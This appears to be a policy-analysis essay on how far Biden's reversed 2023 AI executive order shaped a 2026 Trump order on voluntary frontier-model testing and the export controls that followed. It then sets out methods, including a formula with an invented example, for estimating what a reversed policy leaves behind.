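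This supports the mixed explanation. Officials under pressure to respond to Mythos could choose an approach companies already accepted, and both Anthropic and OpenAI favored the May draft. Without a working example, the White House might have kept improvising. According to press reports that Kahn cites, it had already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos while applying less scrutiny to GPT-5.5.

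The order took over CAISI's method, but the people who had built up this experience did not get control of the new process. Commerce tried to keep CAISI in the lead, but the intelligence agencies also wanted the job. The final order doesn't mention CAISI by name, and Commerce, through NIST's director, is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult.

Britain is another possible source for the design. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the plan followed the British approach. Britain created its testing institute without an order like Biden's, so American officials who copied it would not have needed the 2023 order. The two influences are hard to separate because the British and American institutes had worked closely together since 2024 and tested models in much the same way. Early versions of the June order, or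 interviews with its drafters, could show which example they had in mind.

Biden's AI policy as a whole therefore deserves part of the credit for the 2026 order's form, though the 2023 order deserves only a small share, as it does for AISI itself.

### Whether the Overton window had moved

The June order required a smaller political change than it seemed to. Trump's commerce secretary had kept the voluntary testing program in 2025, when the administration was most hostile to AI safety, so such testing was already acceptable to a Republican government. Trump extended the program and publicly supported it, but he did not bring back the compulsory reporting that set the 2023 order apart from the agreements.

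Biden's order could plausibly have helped make voluntary testing look moderate. An agreement that companies could leave at any time might have seemed harmless next to a legal duty to report. But no official appears to have said so, and Lutnick described the rebranded center as a break with Biden's approach.

Trump's staff did not present the 2023 order as a precedent. The June order opens by praising the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints that the prior administration placed" on AI developers. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which CNAS (2025) reproduces, said Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

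Such criticism is nearly useless as evidence, because Trump's staff would have criticized Biden whether or not they had borrowed from him. In 2025 the White House called its memos on government AI a fundamental shift, even though OMB had copied long passages from Biden's text. Praise for the 2023 order would have been better evidence because it was so unlikely.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that people who saw the June order as a reversal missed its significance, as did those who thought it quietly borrowed from Biden. It treats Section 3(c) as the most important clause because that clause ruled out an FDA for AI, while the rest of the section laid the groundwork for a mandatory system.

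Hassett's remark shows how far the range of policies under debate had widened by then. A senior adviser to a Republican president had publicly suggested something much stricter than Biden's order, which gave the government no power to block a model. But Hassett gave Mythos as the reason, calling it "the first" model of its kind. The idea also had little support higher up. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Tech Policy Press noted that both the May draft and the signed order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

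Two advocates of AI rules also gave the credit to Trump. One of them, Brad Carson, said of Trump's White House that "they have exploded the Overton window", referring to the stricter rules that might follow the June order. Carson's group had campaigned to preserve AISI, so he had good reason to credit Biden's policy if he thought it was responsible. His remark is still compatible with a smaller effect from the 2023 order, which may have widened the range of policies acceptable to Democrats while Republicans needed a Republican president to go first.

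Bannon went further, telling POLITICO that "for the first time it's on a piece of paper". This is wrong, since Biden's 2023 order had already put stricter duties in writing. But it suggests that one of the most prominent conservatives in the debate did not see himself as building on that order, though he may have known about it and preferred not to mention it to his followers.

Industry groups expected the June order to lead to stricter rules. Caleb Max, who heads a trade association for AI companies, said of voluntary rules that "these things typically only get tighter, not looser." The 2023 order is a counterexample, because its compulsory reporting rules ended after fifteen months. If a later president makes the June framework mandatory, there will be stronger evidence that Trump's order moved the Overton window than there is now that Biden's did.

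### The export controls and the accord

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government took its most forceful step of 2026. Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Fable was a version of Mythos with more safeguards, meant for general use. The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

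Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the letter surprised lawyers. Commerce appeared to treat an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it treated remote use of the model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology or code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

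By imposing the controls, a Republican administration showed that it was willing to make an American company withdraw a model, which Biden's 2023 order could not have done. This does not establish that the order made such a step acceptable. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control statute and on rules about foreign military intelligence, whereas Biden had imposed his reporting duty under the Defense Production Act. Biden's January 2025 rule restricting exports of model weights was a closer precedent, but it was a separate policy, and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

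The reported trigger was also specific to 2026. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. Commerce then acted without a review by other agencies, as one of its undersecretaries confirmed at a hearing (S&P Global, 2026).

Several observers doubted that safety was the main motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military use of its models. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought "taking down Anthropic" had become a priority. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) described the June order itself as typical of how Trump governs through broad personal discretion. If these writers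 are right, a president with no interest in AI safety and no earlier policy to copy could have done much the same.

The episode changed what companies could expect. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. That day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary order had created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), said the same of the framework that followed in August.

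When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for review before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. This partly repeated its August 2024 agreement to such testing with AISI. Its plan to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity was newer. Anthropic had just lost its best products for more than two weeks, so it had a strong reason to offer both, whether or not a norm remained from the Biden administration.

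The voluntary commitments of July 2023 are a clearer Biden-era precedent for the September accord than the 2023 order, which came later. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that made those commitments and among the six that accepted the accord's deadlines. The accord also involves outside auditors, which the order did not require of developers, though members of Congress had proposed mandatory audits earlier in 2026.

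### Whether hostility to Biden's order delayed action

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year." If Republicans avoided testing policies because Biden had adopted one, the 2023 order may have slowed the response to Mythos.

Warner was complaining about the revocation, so he compared what happened with a world in which Trump had kept Biden's policy. Whether the 2023 order itself caused a delay depends on what would have happened if Biden had never signed it. Trump would then have had nothing to revoke, but his administration might have been just as reluctant to regulate. Sacks and Musk objected to regulation in general, and Trump worried about losing ground to China.

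The delay after April was also fairly short. Raul Brens Jr. wrote in the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues that roughly two months passed between the announcement of Mythos and a coordinated federal response. Part of that time went to ordinary drafting and arguments between departments, and the cancelled ceremony accounts for only twelve days of it.

Published accounts of the cancellation do not mention Biden's order. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. That hostility could stem partly from the 2023 order, which tied AI safety to a Democratic president. It could equally come from investors who had opposed safety rules since before Biden signed the order.

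If the 2023 order had stayed in force, Anthropic would probably have had to report its training plans and the results of its hacking tests, which might have given officials an earlier warning. But Anthropic gave the government access to Mythos voluntarily, and more reports would not have settled the arguments in May, which were about who should test such models and for how long.

Hostility to Biden's policies may have had more effect on who does the testing. Saif Khan told POLITICO that a civilian agency should be the first point of contact for anything like domestic regulation, and Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House technology adviser, warned that companies might not know whether to deal with CAISI or the new process. If the administration passed over CAISI because it began under Biden, his AI policy left the new arrangement with a disadvantage. There was also a practical reason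 for the choice, since Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not always have access to classified information and lack some of the security agencies' skill in hacking. A White House worried mainly about Mythos might have turned to the NSA even if Trump had founded CAISI.

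## How to estimate the value of what a reversed policy leaves

It is uncertain how much the 2023 order contributed to Trump's testing order. People who decide which policies to fund or campaign for still have to assume something about the value a reversed policy leaves, even if nobody can measure it, as some sceptics conclude from cases like this. Crediting a reversed policy with all the value of a later one assumes that the later one had no chance without it, while giving it no credit assumes that it made no difference. A rough but explicit estimate is usually better than either, because critics can see which number they disagree with.

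### The formula

The residue is the expected value of later outcomes if the government adopts a policy and then reverses it, minus their expected value if the government never adopts it. An expected value is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. When only one later policy is at stake, the formula is:

Residue = (chance with × value with) − (chance without × value without)

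"With" and "without" refer to the earlier policy. Each chance is the probability that the later policy comes about, and each value is what the later policy is worth if it does. The earlier policy can raise that value by helping the later one start sooner or by supplying better rules. It can also lower the value, for instance if drafters copy an outdated threshold. The formula leaves out what the earlier policy achieved while in force, so an estimate of that policy's total value should add this separately.

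### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a government starts a program to test AI models, and its successor cancels the program but keeps the testing office. A later testing regime would be worth 100 units a year until a fixed date, when a permanent law would replace it. If the later government inherits the office, the regime runs for 3.5 years before that date and is worth 350 units. If it has to start from nothing, it needs another six months to begin, so the regime runs for 3 years and is worth 300. The chance of such a regime is 0.90 with the earlier program and 0.80 without it. The residue is then:

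0.90 × 350 − 0.80 × 300 = 315 − 240 = 75 units

Crediting the earlier program with the whole later regime would put its value at 315 units, more than four times the correct figure of 75. People could have expected the other 240 units without the program.

Of the 75 units, 30 come from making the regime more likely, because the program raises the chance of getting 300 units by 0.10. The other 45 come from making it start sooner, because there is a 0.90 chance of gaining an extra 50. If the researcher calculates the effect of the earlier start first, it is worth 40 units and the higher chance is worth 35. The total is the same, and the earlier start contributes more in either order.

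The estimate rises only slightly once the later regime arrives. If the earlier program never prevents a regime that would otherwise have come about, then in eight out of nine cases where the regime arrives, it would have arrived anyway, six months later, and the program added 50 units. In the ninth case, the regime would not have arrived without the program, so the program added all 350. The average is about 83 units, up from 75.

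### Which numbers matter most

Some claim that Biden's order turned Republicans against AI safety. In the formula, such a backlash would lower the chance of a later policy. If it cuts that chance, given the earlier program, from 0.90 to 0.70, the residue falls to 5 units. Below about 0.69, the residue is negative, even though the inherited office still saves six months whenever a regime comes about.

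The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Number changed | Lower value | Residue | Higher value | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with the earlier program (0.90) | 0.80 | 40 | 1.00 | 110 |
| Chance without it (0.80) | 0.70 | 105 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Time saved (6 months) | 3 months | 52.5 | 9 months | 97.5 |
| Value of testing per year (100 units) | 75 | 56 | 125 | 94 |

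The chance of a later regime with the earlier program affects the residue most. Each percentage point changes the residue by 3.5 units, compared with 3 units for the chance without the program. But if a researcher has overestimated both chances by ten points, correcting them only reduces the residue from 75 to 70. The gap between the two chances therefore matters much more than the overall likelihood of a later regime. Freitas-Groff estimates a gap of this kind at 40 percentage points, though not specifically for repealed policies.

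The yearly value of testing affects the size of the residue but can't make it negative. It also doesn't affect what share of the later regime's value the earlier program deserves credit for. Two people who disagree about how useful testing is can still agree that this share is less than a quarter.

Researchers should report a range when they are unsure of a number. If the chance with the earlier program could be between 0.70 and 0.95, the residue could be between 5 and about 93 units, and reporting only a single figure of 75 would hide that uncertainty.

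### Text comparison for templates

Software can search thousands of documents for shared wording, which helps when a reversed policy may have had many imitators. *Cracking the black box of lawmaking* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) used it to compare sections of the Affordable Care Act, the health reform that Congress passed in 2010, with other bills and find out where the law's provisions came from. The bill began as seven pages on mortgage subsidies for service personnel and grew to more than 900 pages. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* explains that this method gives a fairer idea of who deserves credit, because many legislators get their proposals enacted inside someone else's bill. The drafters of a reversed policy are in a similar position if a later government uses their text without saying so.

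*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to April 2025. It compared them with three model bills, which outside groups write for legislators to adapt. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's longer sentences closely matched text in the bill. The paper found only 25 matches. Twelve were with a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine with one from the software company Workday, and four with one from the American Legislative Exchange Council.

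The results depend on how many matching sentences researchers require before they count a bill as a match. A Connecticut bill had too few to count, even though journalists had already linked it to Workday's model bill. Matches with that model bill fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, and Pham and colleagues suggest that critical press coverage and opposition from advocates may partly explain the drop.

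Matching text doesn't show who copied from whom. Four of the bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee model date from 2023, but the committee didn't release its model until that December. Legislators may have amended the bills later, the committee may have borrowed from them, or everyone may have used an older text. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), which counts phrases shared across states' school guidance, also warns that its counts don't show the direction of influence.

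Drafters can also borrow an idea and reword it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compares policy documents by meaning, which could detect reworded borrowing. But it would also flag documents whose drafters had the same idea independently.

Comparing the text of a reversed policy with that of a later one gives better evidence of how the first affected the value of the second than of whether it made the second more likely. Governments usually look for a template after they have decided to act, so a good one mainly saves time or improves the rules. To quantify this, researchers would need to ask the drafters how long they would have taken, and what they would have written, without the earlier text.

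### Career tracking for staff

Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 AI experts for the Biden administration, estimated in April 2025 that about 10 percent of them, or roughly 25 people, still worked for the federal government (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). This is one person's estimate, and Quirarte had resigned 23 days into the new administration, but several other former officials also told Bennett that most of the experts had left.

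A researcher could get a better estimate by checking a list of names against staff directories and public career profiles on the same date each year. The list should also record where people went, because some could still return to government.

Such a list can't show who would have joined the government anyway, but job advertisements give some idea. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) found that the share of federal technical job listings asking for AI skills grew from zero in 2016 to about 9 percent in 2024. Only about a quarter of all the AI listings appeared from 2024 onward. Agencies were therefore already looking for these skills before the 2023 order could have had much effect, so attributing every later hire to the order would overstate its influence.

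Headcounts can also be misleading because a few people in the right office may matter more than hundreds elsewhere. CAISI kept testing models even though most of the experts hired in Biden's recruitment drive had left government. A more useful input to the formula than headcount is how much longer the later work would have taken without the people who stayed.

### Dated surveys for the Overton window

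Surveys that repeat the same questions can show whether and when officials became more willing to support a policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that each asked roughly 500 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships whether the government should regulate AI. Support rose from 56 percent in spring 2022 to 74 percent in May and June 2023, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

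Biden signed his order four months after the later survey ended, so it can't have caused the increase. A researcher with surveys only from 2022 and 2024 might easily have attributed the increase to the order. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences.

Local officials don't write federal law, and legislators are harder to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got 129 replies. Even if those 129 were a random sample, a percentage based on their answers could be off by about nine points in either direction. Legislators who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in it. The survey is still valuable because it recorded opinions from before ChatGPT, which nobody can collect now.

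Regular polls could make this estimate easier. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes a recurring anonymous poll of Ohio's legislature, which included six questions on AI in March 2026 and received 40 replies. If the pollsters keep asking the same questions, they will have a record of opinion before and after any AI law that Ohio adopts or repeals. But because the poll is anonymous, they won't know whether individual legislators changed their minds or different people replied.

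A survey on its own also can't show why opinion changed. Pollsters could learn more by telling a random half of respondents that a proposal had been part of Biden's order, then comparing support in the two halves. This would show whether the connection with Biden now helps or hurts the proposal, but not what politicians would think if he had never signed the order.

### Comparison with places that never had the policy

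The best evidence about habits, such as a company's practice of publishing test results, comes from similar places that never adopted the policy. *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018) uses this approach to study the Swiss canton of Vaud, which required its citizens to vote in federal referendums from 1925 to 1948, apart from a wartime break. The police went to non-voters' homes to collect a fine of more than an ordinary worker's hourly wage.

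No single canton was similar enough to Vaud, so Bechtel and colleagues built a "synthetic control", an average of cantons without compulsory voting, weighted so that its turnout before 1925 closely matched Vaud's. While the rule was in force, turnout in Vaud was about 30 percentage points higher than in the synthetic control. After Vaud abolished the rule, the difference fell to roughly zero. If even half of the men who first became eligible under compulsory voting had acquired a lasting habit, the difference should have fallen only to about 22 points.

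After the repeal, average turnout in Vaud was 35 percent, about 8 points below the average of the other cantons. Most of that gap disappeared once the comparison accounted for differences between the cantons, so the raw gap would wrongly suggest that compulsory voting had done lasting damage.

Bechtel and colleagues then pretended that each of the 14 comparison cantons had introduced compulsory voting and repeated the calculation. None of these false effects was as large as the effect in Vaud. With 14 cantons, the lowest probability this test can give that the finding is due to chance is about 7 percent. A researcher who compared the United States with four other countries could get no lower than 25 percent by the same method.

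*Compulsory Voting, Voter Turnout and Asymmetrical Habit-formation* (2017) provides similar evidence from Austria by comparing towns on either side of a border between two states with different voting rules. Compulsory voting raised turnout by 3.4 points, and turnout returned to its earlier level after the rule ended.

This method could work for state AI laws because there are many other states to compare. It is much less useful for a federal order that applied to the whole country at once. It also fails if a policy changes behavior in places that never adopted it. For example, if a developer publishes a safety framework because of California's law, people in Texas can read it too, so researchers can't use Texas to estimate what would have happened without the law.

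### Contribution analysis when there is no comparison group

Evaluators who have only one case often use contribution analysis, which the evaluation specialist John Mayne introduced in *Addressing attribution through contribution analysis* (2001). It tests whether a program was one of the causes of a result, without trying to show that it was the only one. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* sets out Mayne's six steps:

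1. State exactly which cause and effect are in question.
2. Describe how the program was supposed to lead to the result, and what could have gone wrong.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write up the case that the program contributed, including the objections to it.
5. Look for more evidence where the case is weak.
6. Revise the case, and repeat the earlier steps if necessary.

One possible causal chain behind the June 2026 order is that AISI's founding led to its testing agreements, which led the White House to choose voluntary testing. The last link is the weakest, so evaluators should put most of their effort into examining it with process tracing.

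TASO's *Contribution analysis*, a guide from a British center that studies what works in higher education, gives four conditions for concluding that a program contributed to an outcome. There must be a reasoned account of how the program would work, people must have carried it out, the expected steps must have happened, and the evaluator must have assessed other influences. For the 2023 order, the hardest part is assessing those other influences, especially the alarm over Mythos.

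Kane, Levine and colleagues have applied the method to policy advocacy, testing in two cases whether an initiative or campaign had contributed to a policy outcome. They recommend short, evidence-based accounts that coalitions can use to plan what to do next.

The method does not produce the numbers the formula needs. Mayne says in *Assessing the relative importance of causal factors* that the method can't by itself estimate how large a cause was or how it compares with others, and doubts that these questions have quantitative answers. An evaluator might correctly conclude that an inherited testing office contributed to a later regime whether the residue was 5 units or 75, so someone still has to judge how likely the regime would have been without the office.

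### Predictions recorded before the outcome

Forecasters can estimate how likely a later event would be without the earlier policy, and their estimates are more credible if they write them down before anyone knows what happened. Once an event has occurred, people tend to see it as inevitable, so they overestimate how likely it was without the policy. Supporters of the policy may instead underestimate that likelihood.

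Brad Carson offered a partial example before the 2024 election, when he forecast that the next president would keep the agencies' specifications. OMB later reused text from M-24-10, which fits his forecast, but he gave no probability and did not say what agencies would have written if Biden had never signed the order.

A better forecast would give both probabilities in the formula. For instance, before Congress votes on the AI Security and Innovation Act, forecasters could estimate how likely the government is to be testing frontier models in 2032 if the act passes and a later Congress repeals it, and how likely if the act never passes.

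Only one of these situations can occur, so the other forecast can never be checked. Even the forecast that can be checked is hard to grade on its own, because an event with a 90 percent chance fails to happen one time in ten. Readers would have to judge the forecasters by their record on many other questions.

The gap between two such forecasts can also exaggerate a policy's effect. A Congress that passes an AI law is probably more worried about AI than one that does not, and that worry would make later testing more likely even if the law did nothing. Forecasters can avoid this by imagining that the vote went the other way for a trivial reason, such as a few absent members, while everything else stayed the same.

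### Double counting

Even groups that report honestly can claim more in total than a policy achieved. Suppose two groups campaigned for the program in the invented example, and it would have failed if either had stayed out. Each can truthfully say that the 75 units would not exist without its work, so their claims add up to 150 units. If instead either group could have won alone, neither made a difference given the other's campaign, and their claims add up to zero.

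The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. It gives each group the average of what it adds across every order in which the groups could have joined the campaign. In both cases, each group would get 37.5 units. But the result depends on who counts as a participant. If the president's staff were also indispensable and the calculation included them, each share would fall to 25 units.

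A funder needs to know what its money would change. Suppose two campaigns each cost the equivalent of 45 units, and their only benefit is a residue worth 75 units, which they leave only if both go ahead. If one is already funded and sure to go ahead, paying for the other gains 75 units for 45. If the funder has to pay for both, it spends 90 units to gain 75. If two funders each pay for one campaign, assuming the other will go ahead anyway, both could think they are getting a bargain while together they lose 15 units.

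Evaluators can also mistakenly count the same effect under two channels. In the invented example, experienced staff might save six months partly because they reuse the old testing agreements. Counting the 45 units for this saving under both staff and templates would give a residue of 120 instead of 75. Evaluators can avoid this by first estimating the total difference between having everything the earlier policy left and having none of it, then dividing that total among the channels.

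The same problem arises when several earlier policies contributed to one result. AISI drew on both the companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 and the 2023 order. If separate evaluations credit each of them with all the time the institute later saved, adding the two estimates would count that time twice.
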